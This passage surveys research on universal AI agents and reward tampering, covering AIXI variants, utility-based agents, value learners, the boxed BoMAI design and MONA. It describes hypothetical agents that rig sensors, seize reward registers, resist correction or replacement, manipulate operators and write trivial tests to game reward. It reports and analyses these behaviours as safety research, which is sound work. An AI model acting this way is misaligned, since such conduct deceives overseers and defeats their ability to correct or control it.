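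*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which a team based mostly at Google published in November 2025, extends joint prediction to worlds with many agents. Each hypothesis is a complete universe that contains the agent itself. As an alternative to reflective oracles, the team constructed a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor, which lets these agents predict one another without an infinite regress. They proved that this predictor exists and that agents based on it have a grain of truth.

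A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same code can describe both. The Solomonoff prior therefore gives the universe with similar agents a higher probability. Under this prior, an agent's policy provably always carries some information about its environment, including any other agents there.

An agent of this kind can use its own choice to predict what similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice. In standard game theory, the rational choice is to defect, since one player's choice does not cause the other's. These agents also provably converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each plays nearly optimally given its own beliefs, including beliefs about its similarity to others.

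The agents still receive reward in their percepts and maximize its discounted sum, so the incentive to control it remains. Their beliefs about similar agents could affect whether they act on it. Suppose the register can be overwritten only if two identical robots try at the same moment. Each robot earns a reward of 9,000 if they succeed, nothing if its attempt fails, and 166 if it cleans instead. A robot that believes its twin has a 1% chance of trying, whatever it does, expects 90 from an attempt, so it cleans. If it instead believes its twin is 50% likely to try whenever it does, it expects 4,500 and makes the attempt. Such beliefs could also discourage tampering if people would miss a single attempt but notice many robots trying at once. These examples are inferences from the agents' definition, and the team doesn't state them as results.

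### Utility over computations

Wyeth and Hutter count infra-Bayesian physicalism among the more extreme departures from AIXI's framework. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2021 as a theory of how an agent can learn about a physical world that includes the agent itself. Each hypothesis describes both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world is running, and the agent locates itself in the world by finding its own program among them. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent uses sets of probability distributions and plans for the worst one in the set, so it can learn something useful even if no single hypothesis describes the world exactly.

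Utility in this framework depends on which computations the world runs and what they output. The agent receives no reward signal unless someone adds one. If the designers could specify the computations that correspond to people living well, the agent would value those directly and would gain nothing by writing a 1 to a reward register. The argument that the agent would seize control of its reward would then fail at its first step, which assumes that the agent maximizes a sum of rewards.

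If designers defined utility in terms of the inputs that the agent's own program receives, the agent would again have an incentive to control those inputs. Even with a better utility function, the agent might take resources from people to run more of the computations it values. A feature of the framework that Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle may encourage this. Under this principle, running an additional computation can never lower the value the agent assigns to a world, so the agent could value adding happy lives but not preventing miserable ones.

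## Universal agents with a different objective

Kosoy's agent differs from AIXI in both its hypotheses and its objective. Since 2011, several researchers have kept AIXI's universal mixture and planning and changed only what the agent maximizes, which can show how much of the seizure argument depends on reward alone.

### Judging plans by the present utility function

*Learning What to Value* (2011) is the paper by Daniel Dewey whose appendix predicted that reward maximizers would behave badly. Its alternative is the observation-utility agent. The designers give this agent a utility function U, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. After a history h, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

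$$\sum_{f} P(f\mid ha)\,U(f)$$

where f ranges over the complete histories that could follow. AIXI is a special case, because a sum of rewards is also a function of the history. With another U, the percept doesn't need to contain a reward at all.

Welch objected that this is still a reward maximizer, since some hardware has to compute U and the agent could tamper with it. Dewey answered that the agent uses its present function to compare futures, rather than trying to make the computed number large. It therefore has no reason to alter the function unless doing so would lead to futures that the present function scores highly.

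Suppose the house robot has 10,000 minutes left, and U counts how many hourly pictures from the robot's camera show a clean kitchen. The robot could rewrite U to return 1 every minute whatever happens, and then stop cleaning.

| Plan | Score under the present function | Score under whichever function is then in place |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 166 | 166 |
| Rewrite the function and stop cleaning | 0 | About 10,000 |
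| Hold an old picture of a clean kitchen in front of the camera | 166 | 166 |

The observation-utility agent uses the middle column, so it rejects the rewrite. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls an agent that uses the last column "hedonistic" and proves that such an agent will replace its utility function with one that is always 1. It also describes an "ignorant" agent, which plans as if self-modification had no effect on its later actions. That agent assigns the same value to modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it might do either.

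In his 2012 paper, Hibbard proves that an agent that judges plans by its current utility function will never replace its program. The proof assumes a constant discount rate, an environment that can't read or alter the program, and an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement.

This protection does not cover the case in the last row of the table, where the picture satisfies the present function as well as cleaning does and is more reliable if people sometimes spill things. Alex Mennen makes the general point in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a reply to a proposal to replace AIXI's rewards with a utility over the whole history. The new function still depends only on what the agent can see, so the agent could satisfy it by feeding itself false observations. The delusion box posed the same problem for Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent.

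The designers also have to write U, a task that using reward was supposed to avoid. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warns that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and that the program may not match human intentions well. His example is a system that looks for a process to eliminate cancerous cells from a human body, a goal that killing the patient would also achieve.

### Utility computed from a learned model

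Hibbard proposed to deal with false observations by computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, including its actions, and then computes utility from the state of that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, who are out of sight but who he believes are resting in the kitchen. His motives depend on that belief, not on what he currently sees. Watching a film deceives his eyes without changing what he believes about the dogs.

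He supports the proposal with a small example. The world contains three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if the old r and v differed and false if they matched, except that this result is flipped 1% of the time. The agent normally observes s and v but never r. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace both observations with values of its choice. Its utility is 1 when its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

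During a training period, the agent can learn that the box changes only its observations. Without the box, the observations almost always cycle through seven patterns. If the agent switches the box on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been, so something other than the observations must have kept advancing through the cycle while the box was on. The shortest model that explains this contains a third variable, and the utility function is defined in terms of that variable.

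Since r is always the previous s, an agent that leaves the box off has just seen the answer and can guess correctly every time. If it switches the box on, it has to extrapolate from the last values it saw, and the 1% reversals make its predictions gradually less accurate.

| Steps since the agent last saw s | Chance that its best guess is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 7 | 96% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 700 | 50% |

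So the agent leaves the box off. In a second case, the utility depends on a variable that the agent observes directly, which makes faking it more tempting. The variable keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random, and the agent must predict it one step ahead. With the box off, the agent is right in three steps out of four and half the time in the fourth, for an average of 0.875. With the box always on, the average falls to 0.5, because the box can show the agent a matching value, but utility is calculated from the variable in the model.

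In both cases, the agent avoids the box because it needs information. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic world. If there were no 1% reversals, an agent that had learned the pattern could predict r forever without observing anything more, so using the box would neither help nor hurt it.

Hibbard presents these as examples, not as a proof for a broad class of agents. The main difficulty is that the designers must define utility before the agent has learned its model. They can only supply a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and an algorithm that searches the model for a match. The description may match nothing or several things. Hibbard accepts that the method can't work in arbitrary environments, but he expects it to work in the physical world, which designers know a good deal about.

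The matching would be harder for AIXI. Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable model, while AIXI averages over infinitely many programs. Two programs that predict the same percepts may represent John Smith differently, or one may not represent him at all. A utility function for AIXI would need to identify him in every program with substantial weight.

### Learning the utility from rewards

If designers can't write the utility function, the agent might learn it. Dewey's paper also describes a value learner, which has a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, this agent weights each possible future by the chance of bringing it about and by the probabilities the utility functions would have in that future. The second weighting creates a new opportunity for manipulation, because the agent may be able to bring about a future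 in which the evidence favors an easily satisfied utility function. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out conditions under which this becomes a problem and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

Everitt and Hutter made the problem concrete in their 2016 paper with an agent that uses its reward signal as evidence about the true utility function. The judge's inner reward now follows that function, but d<sub>s</sub> may still change it before it reaches the agent. The agent keeps two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, taking into account any tampering with its sensor. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) is the resulting probability of reward r in state s if the judge is honest and the sensor passes the reward on unchanged.

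They prove that, without further constraints, this agent gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximizer. Their chess example shows how it would cheat. The agent can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it considers two utility functions. One assigns −1 to a loss and has probability 2/3, and the other assigns +1 to a loss and has probability 1/3. Both assign 0 to the neutral position. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1, the evidence will fit only the second function. The agent foresees that it will then be certain that losing is good, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

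Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to permit only "consistency preserving" actions, for which

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

holds for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. In other words, the rewards that the agent expects to observe must have the same probabilities as the rewards it would expect from an honest judge.

| Action | Chance of observing 1 | Chance that an honest judge gives 1 | Permitted | Value |
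|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose and rig the sensor to report 1 | 1 | 1/3 | No | 1 |
| Lose with an honest sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Reach the neutral position with an honest sensor | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |

Among the permitted actions, the neutral position is best. By the theorem behind this, a permitted action a is worth

$$\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\Big[\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s)\Big]$$

The formula no longer contains the reward. The agent evaluates states of the world by its current beliefs about utility, so it has no incentive to wirehead. The proof relies on the rule that an action is permitted only if the agent's updated beliefs about utility would, on average, equal its present ones. This condition is closely related to a principle of Armstrong's. The agent can still learn, because the reward it actually receives can change its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter give the example of checking a fridge for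 milk, where deciding to look shouldn't make you believe there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

The designers don't have to list the actions that count as wireheading, since the test uses only the agent's own probabilities. In a toy experiment with five situations and four sensor settings, the ordinary reward maximizer always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum reward of 3. The constrained agent inferred its beliefs about utility from two states known to be honest. Under most parameter settings, it permitted itself only states with an honest sensor.

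The condition doesn't exclude every delusion, however. Suppose that the two utility functions in the chess example were equally likely. A sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would pass the test after a loss, because both rewards would still have a probability of 1/2. The agent would then draw the opposite of the right conclusion from whatever it saw. The theorem gives the agent no reason either to swap the rewards or to avoid swapping them. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent will delude itself only if it has an incentive, because they argue that tampering usually takes deliberate effort that the agent could spend on something else.

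The theorem also covers only one action and one reward. AIXI plans over a long future, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend the theorem to sequences of actions and how to make B and C agree in general. Extracting C from B requires some states in which the designers are sure that nobody has tampered with the sensor.

A less obvious problem is that the pool may include a utility function such as u(s) = d<sub>s</sub>(u′(s)), which assigns to each state whatever reward the sensor reports there, even if the sensor is rigged. This is the proximal hypothesis restated as a belief about what is valuable. Everitt and Hutter point out that no observed reward can be evidence against it, with or without tampering. An agent that was certain of it could rig its sensor and still pass the consistency test, since it would both expect a reward of 1 and consider that reward correct. They suggest that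 such functions may have too little prior weight to matter. But a simplicity prior based on program length gives more weight to shorter programs, and for an agent that models its own hardware, the function that reads the sensor could well be shorter than one that defines a won game or a clean kitchen.

### Separate remedies for the function and its inputs

In their paper on reward tampering, which first appeared in 2019, Everitt and colleagues treat rewriting the reward function and feeding it false information as separate problems with separate remedies. They use "reward function" to mean the program that scores states, whether it runs inside the agent or on a computer nearby.

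Their remedy for tampering with the reward function is current-reward-function optimization, which generalizes Dewey's test and goes back to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximizes the sum of R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>) over future states S<sub>t</sub>, where Θ<sub>t</sub> is the reward function in place at time t. The modified agent maximizes the sum of R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>), so it scores all future states with the function it has when planning.

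Everitt and colleagues study what happens when the designers want to correct the reward function, using a grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The function is corrected if the agent walks past the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | How it treats the reward function | What it collects |
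|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Changes it to reward both | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and foresees that changes will affect its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its current function and plans as if it would never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles | Diamonds |
| Tries to learn what the user intends | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

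The agent in the second row prevents the user from correcting a mistake, though it doesn't tamper in the usual sense. Dewey's test has this effect whenever the present function is wrong and the agent understands that a new function would change its behavior. The agent in the third row ignores that change in behavior, so it lets itself be corrected, but it also wouldn't protect a good function from an accident.

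The guarantees for both agents that use their current function require that nobody else reacts to the function itself. If other agents could read it, an agent might change it to convince them that it was willing to cooperate. The guarantees also require the score to depend only on the state of the world, not on which function is in place.

The learner in the fourth row can still have an incentive to gather more information about the user's wishes. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcibly interrogate the user. Its designers must also specify how the user's feedback relates to the user's wishes. If they get this wrong, the learner may ignore a valid correction. An alternative design predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and optimizes that function. This agent can learn the relationship from experience, but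 it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

None of this stops an agent from feeding false observations to an unchanged reward function. In a second version of the grid world, the agent sees four tiles at a time and can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. An ordinary reward maximizer covers all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

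Everitt and colleagues describe two remedies for this. One bases the reward on the entire history, including the agent's actions. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the reward function can give reward only as long as the agent follows that policy, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying its inputs. In the grid world, the function could reward going up one step, then right, then stopping. But anyone who could write such a function could usually program the policy directly.

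Hibbard's more practical remedy makes the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that remembers taping diamonds to its lens doesn't believe that they are in the goal area. But the reward function has to read those beliefs correctly, and their format may change as the agent learns. For example, one version of the agent's model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first format would read the second as 10% confidence. The agent therefore also has to evaluate plans with its current model, and again it will either protect that model from changes or ignore the effects of changing it.

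Combining the remedies produces an agent that, under the stated assumptions, has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function or its inputs. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent still needs a good reward function.

### AIXI with a general utility function

None of these proposals fully worked out what it means for AIXI itself to maximize something other than reward. In their December 2025 paper on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter supply the definition. Their agent uses AIXI's universal mixture ξ and chooses the policy

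$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\int u\,dP_{\xi^\pi}$$

The integral averages the utility u over all the histories that might result from policy π, weighted by their probability under ξ. The function u can assign values to both finite and infinite histories, which matters if one interprets missing probability as death. The definition includes AIXI and the knowledge-seeking agents as special cases.

Some utility functions have no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses it. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Pressing one step later is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing, so no policy is best.

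They rule out such cases by requiring u to be continuous, so that a long enough beginning of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. The utility in the button example is not continuous, because after a million steps of waiting it could still be anywhere between 0 and nearly 1. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous u. A discounted count of clean-kitchen pictures is continuous, since pictures far in the future hardly affect the total. A utility that equals 1 if the kitchen eventually becomes clean and stays clean forever is not continuous, because no finite part of a history can determine whether that will happen.

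Wyeth and Hutter suggest that a utility function chosen by the user may be desirable for safety. Their theorem makes such an agent well defined but doesn't determine which u to choose. The function takes a history as its input, so if a false picture and a clean kitchen lead to the same history, every u gives them the same value. The history includes the agent's actions, so a suitable u could penalize the ones that put the picture there, but the user would have to recognize those actions among all the ways of deceiving a camera.

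*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies rewards that the agent can't observe directly. If two states differ in reward but no experiment could tell them apart, the agent can't learn which one it is in, even when every mistake is reversible. The paper therefore defines reward by what would happen if the agent acted in various ways from its present state. It proves that for every continuous reward function of this kind, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average.

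Its example is a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box. The machine can open a shutter to look, but doing so ruins the paperclips, so it should look only occasionally. This lets an agent value things it isn't currently observing. However, the result of an experiment is still a percept. If the house robot's utility depends on what its camera would show if it drove to the kitchen, a painted screen in the kitchen doorway could satisfy it.

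### Resources without a reward channel

Suppose all of this succeeds, and the house robot has a correct utility function that gives 1 for each step in which the kitchen is really clean. The robot would have no use for the reward register, but controlling the house could still be useful to it.

The patient agent that had seized its reward found it worth giving up 100 steps of reward to make its position safer. By the same calculation, an equally patient cleaning robot that faces the same risk of somebody permanently stopping the cleaning would leave the kitchen dirty for 100 steps to lock that person out.

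Hibbard's agents would also gain from observing more of their environment. In his second case, the agent averages 0.875 because it can't foresee every fourth value. A sensor that revealed those values in advance would raise the average to 1, so the agent would give up as much as 0.125 per step to have one. Hibbard writes that model-based utility functions may motivate agents to increase their ability to observe the environment, and that agents may modify themselves to gain computing resources. Everitt and colleagues' guarantees cover only tampering. They leave side effects, and other instrumental goals that come from the objective itself, to future work.

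The strength of the motive depends on the objective. A robot whose objective is one clean kitchen soon runs out of uses for extra resources. It also has to interrupt its work to fortify the house, whereas an agent that has rigged its reward register has no such work to interrupt. A robot whose objective is to have every kitchen in the city clean could use more robots, more electricity and access to other people's homes.

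The two kinds of agent would also react differently to being replaced. A reward maximizer loses reward if its successor doesn't keep the register at 1, whereas the cleaning robot has no reason to resist a successor that cleans equally well. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a bodyguard robot that might best serve its goal by blocking bullets with its own body. But if the designers had defined "clean" wrongly and wanted to install a robot with a better definition, the cleaning robot would count the change as a loss and have the same reason to stop them as it had to lock the door.

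## An agent with short episodes, a sealed room and a penalty on memory

A reward-maximizing agent gains nothing by seizing control of its reward if it does so too late to affect any reward it counts. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, used this idea to design Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. Like AIXI, BoMAI receives reward as part of its percept and considers a class of hypotheses that includes every computable world. It differs from AIXI in its horizon, its physical surroundings and its prior. Its designers call it "unambitious", meaning that it has no incentive to gain power outside its room.

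### The room and the episode

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door, where a human operator sits in front of a screen. At each step, BoMAI prints some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator might ask for a research proposal and reward it according to how promising it looks.

An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer completes the episode by entering a reward of 0 for every remaining step before the door opens. The next episode begins when an operator comes in and starts it, which locks the door again.

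BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and by then the computer has recorded all of that episode's rewards. A plan to take over the world would therefore succeed too late to increase the reward BoMAI is maximizing. Being switched off between episodes would not reduce that reward either.

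Short episodes would not be enough without the sealed room. The house robot needed 1,000 minutes to overwrite its reward register, so with one-hour episodes it would clean the kitchen and collect its reward of 1. But a more capable robot that could overwrite the register in 20 minutes would do so and collect a reward of 40. Any damage that appeared after the hour ended would not affect its choice. So how short an episode has to be depends on how fast the agent can act, which its designers may not know.

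The sealed room would not be enough without short episodes either. An agent that also counted rewards from later episodes could persuade the operator to leave the room and arrange for a more generous successor.

Cohen and colleagues sketch a design for the sealed room. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage. He types by blocking laser beams with his hands. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. They think a large company could afford the design and that the operator would face much less risk than a coal miner.

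### Exploration through a mentor

At the start of each episode, BoMAI either acts for itself or hands the whole episode over to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator. The probability of a handover is

$$p=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot \mathrm{IG}\}$$

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain from the episode, both about the world and about how the mentor acts, and η is a constant that the designers choose. With η = 2, an expected gain of 0.1 gives a 20% chance of a handover, and a gain of 0.5 or more makes it certain.

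In the forum discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen says that an information-seeking agent that explored on its own would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't a "weird cheat code". A mentor can leave out such experiments.

When BoMAI acts for itself, it picks the single most probable world-model and follows the best policy according to that model. AIXI instead averages over all its hypotheses, so it could find a slip of paper worth testing at odds of 1 to 1,024. BoMAI ignores a hypothesis about tampering as long as another hypothesis is more probable, but if the tampering hypothesis ever becomes the most probable, BoMAI acts as though that hypothesis were certain.

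### The memory-cell hypothesis

The argument about the door shows that affecting the outside world is in fact useless to BoMAI. BoMAI also has to believe this, but it starts out knowing nothing about doors or operators.

The rewards of a finished episode are numbers in a computer's memory, which someone could change later. BoMAI might therefore suppose that its reward is whatever a certain memory cell will eventually hold, not the number the operator typed. This is a version of the proximal hypothesis. BoMAI could then plan to trick the operator so that, once outside, he starts a process that sets the cell to 1. If honest work earns 6 in a ten-step episode, a successful alteration would earn up to 10 under this hypothesis.

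The sealed room doesn't guard against this hypothesis, because the alteration happens after the episode. Experience may not rule it out either, since both hypotheses predict the same percepts as long as nobody has altered the memory. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a causal diagram that makes an agent look safe doesn't guarantee that it will behave safely. The agent acts on its own model, which may include causal links that the diagram lacks.

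### A Turing machine with two phases

They propose a prior that should make the memory-cell hypothesis less probable than the alternative. Each world-model is a Turing machine that reads BoMAI's actions and some random bits, and writes observations and rewards. It has two work tapes, one with ℓ cells and one of unlimited length, and it alternates between two phases.

| Phase | Short tape | Unlimited tape | Output |
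|---|---|---|---|
| During an episode | Available | Head cannot move | The machine writes observations and rewards |
| Between episodes | Available | Available | The machine can write nothing |

An accurate model of the sealed room fits this design well because it has to track only the room during the episode, and the room can be in a limited number of states. After the episode, the model can use the unlimited tape to compute what happened in the rest of the world, since none of that could have affected the room while the episode was running.

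The memory-cell model can't postpone this work, because it must write the episode's rewards before the episode ends, and in this model those rewards depend on what the operator will do after he leaves. It therefore has to simulate part of the outside world on the short tape, which should take extra cells.

The prior then penalizes memory. In the 2021 version, a model with ℓ cells and S internal states has a weight proportional to

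$$\frac{1}{S^2N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S}$$

where N<sub>S</sub> is the number of machines with S states and β is a number between 0 and 1. The fraction favors simple machines, much as the Solomonoff prior does. The second factor is the penalty, which counts internal states too, because a machine with twice as many states can store one more bit.

Suppose the memory-cell model needs 20 more units of memory than the honest one, but the fraction favors it by 30 bits. With β = 1/2, the penalty is only 20 bits, so the memory-cell model is still about 1,000 times as probable. With β = 1/10, the honest model is about 100 billion times as probable. According to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an earlier version of the design used an "amnesia antechamber", which the new prior made unnecessary.

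### The theorems and their assumptions

| Result | What it states | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exploration | The squared handover probabilities have a finite expected sum | BoMAI gives some weight to the true world and to the mentor's true policy, and its prior has finite entropy |
| Human-level reward | In the long run, BoMAI's expected reward per episode is at least the mentor's, up to an arbitrarily small gap | The same |
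| Eventual benignity | As β goes to 0, so does the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to models that are not benign | Accurate models that are not benign need more memory than the true one, and nobody has tampered with the computer |

The first result holds because BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, and each handover is expected to remove some of it. More exactly, the sum is at most

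$$\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

where Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, and w(π<sup>h</sup>) and w(μ) are the prior weights of the mentor's policy and the true world. The handover probability therefore shrinks to zero, but BoMAI may never stop asking for help altogether. If the probability in episode i were 1/i, the squares would have a finite sum although the expected number of handovers would be infinite.

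The second result holds because BoMAI's forecasts become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's, and it chooses the policy its model rates highest. If it kept doing clearly worse than the mentor, one of those forecasts would have to keep being wrong. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, since people don't learn everything their observations could teach them, but they offer this as speculation.

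In the third result, a world-model is "benign" if the reward it predicts corresponds to some feature of the real world that BoMAI's actions in that episode can't influence through events outside the room. The number the operator types is such a feature, but the later content of a memory cell isn't. The proof first shows that the model BoMAI chooses eventually becomes accurate for the actions BoMAI takes. By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. If β is small enough, BoMAI probably stops choosing models that use more memory than the true one, which leaves only benign models.

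How small β must be depends on facts that no designer knows. The proof gives 99% confidence only if the true model starts with more than 100 times the combined weight of all models that use more memory. If the fraction in the prior favors the simplest machine over the true one by 1,000 bits, β must be below 2<sup>−1000</sup>. A true model that needs 1,000 cells would then start with a weight of around 2<sup>−1,000,000</sup>. The bound on exploration has this weight in its denominator, so it would be enormous. A milder penalty might work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

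### Evidence for the assumption about memory

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that modeling a larger environment takes more memory. They ran no new experiments, but used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control problems, as it stood on 3 September 2019. For each problem, they picked the agent with the smallest network from the neural-network agents that scored above the median. They used the width of the network's widest hidden layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables that describe the problem's state as a proxy for the environment's size. They left out problems in which the agent sees raw pixels.

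| Problem | State variables listed | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width generally rises with size, but the last two rows have the same number of variables and differ fourfold in width, so difficulty matters too. Programmers chose these widths, which may not be the smallest that would have worked. At least half of these agents learn which actions bring reward without modeling the environment.

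Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They say a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but that they found no data of this kind. Even that test would be incomplete, because the true model has to be right about every possible action, while its rival only has to be nearly right about the actions BoMAI takes. The rival could save memory by modeling the room badly in situations that never arise, and use that memory for a crude model of the outside world.

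### Before the limit

Eventual benignity gives no date by which BoMAI becomes harmless and no bound on what it might do before then. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued, about the earlier version, that a theorem of this kind may not need special machinery, because whenever BoMAI acts on a false model, the model makes a wrong prediction and loses weight, so this can happen only finitely many times. Cohen replied that he wanted a result that didn't depend on dangerous trial and error, but the theorem doesn't exclude such trials. If BoMAI acted on the memory-cell hypothesis and succeeded even once, somebody would have tampered with the computer, and the theorem would no longer apply.

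Cohen suspects that BoMAI would be unambitious for its whole life. The 2021 paper argues informally that BoMAI would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this, and long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible for ordinary plans. But learning this doesn't count against the memory-cell hypothesis, which also predicts zeros after the door opens unless someone alters them.

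BoMAI is also impossible to run in practice. It would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, and search all possible sequences of actions. Even with only two actions per step, an episode of 50 steps has about 10<sup>15</sup> sequences.

### An operator who can be misled

BoMAI still maximizes a reward signal inside the room. Wei Dai pointed out in the forum discussion that it would manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward if it could. The design removes its incentive to secure future reward, but any false belief the operator acquires could persist after they leave the room.

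Dai also gave an example of how the door can distort BoMAI's answers. Someone describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI has a reason to say no, because the patient would otherwise leave and the remaining steps would bring no reward. In an episode of 20 steps with a reward of 0.8 each, BoMAI would lose 12 in total reward if the patient left after the fifth step. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can judge without leaving the room.

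For harder questions, BoMAI therefore aims for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues reply that a wrong answer from an unambitious agent is not a catastrophe, so people can learn from it. People can test a proposal outside the room, find the fault, and return to ask for the strongest argument against the next one. Christiano objected that people who relied on such an adviser would soon fall behind others whose AI systems had fewer restrictions.

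BoMAI could also demand high rewards by threatening to cause damage outside the room, but it would need the operator to carry out the threat. Cohen and colleagues think the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

They also propose two variants meant to produce correct answers. In one, two agents debate in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator estimates the probability of an event after talking to BoMAI, and BoMAI's score is the logarithm of the probability he gave to the actual outcome. For an event with a 90% chance, moving the operator's estimate from 50% to 90% raises the expected score from −0.69 to −0.33. BoMAI predicts the outcome from a log of past events that it treats as independent of its actions, so it does not expect to be able to influence the outcome.

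### Short horizons in trained systems

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a short horizon without a sealed room. Its method reinforces an action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for all the rewards that follow it. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

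The first experiment used a small grid world with blocks and a camera. An ordinary learner blocked the camera and then scored twice, while one trained with the new method scored with one block, as intended. In the second experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. The new method earned less reward in training but produced code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

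Farquhar and colleagues prove that their agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it may still gain by deceiving the overseer about the present step. Training therefore no longer encourages long schemes, but an agent might pursue one for other reasons. The method also rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognize, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for current systems.

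The overseer must also judge an action without looking at its outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step schemes could return. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid-world test, describes the extreme case, in which approval depends so heavily on outcomes that the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

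## Programs that approximate AIXI

BoMAI, like AIXI, can't run on any real computer. Several programs derived from AIXI can, but they consider fewer hypotheses, plan less far ahead, or both. To seize control of its reward deliberately, the house robot would have to represent its reward as a register it can change. It would also have to plan far enough ahead to include the reward it would gain from the change, and either try the necessary actions or predict their effect without trying them.

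### How hard AIXI is to approximate

An agent is limit-computable if some program's guesses at its action eventually settle on the right one. In 2015, Hutter and Jan Leike proved that exact AIXI is not limit-computable in general, although Hutter had earlier described it that way. A version that accepts any action whose value is within some small ε of the best is limit-computable.

The difference comes from ties and near-ties. A program can estimate the value of each action more and more accurately, but it can't determine how accurate its latest estimates are. Suppose two actions are worth the same, and the first looks better by 0.1, then worse by 0.01, then better by 0.001. The program's choice of the best action may switch back and forth forever. If the program only needs an action whose value is within 0.01 of the best, it can keep its current choice until the other action looks better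 by more than 0.005. Once the estimates are accurate enough, this never happens again, so the choice settles.

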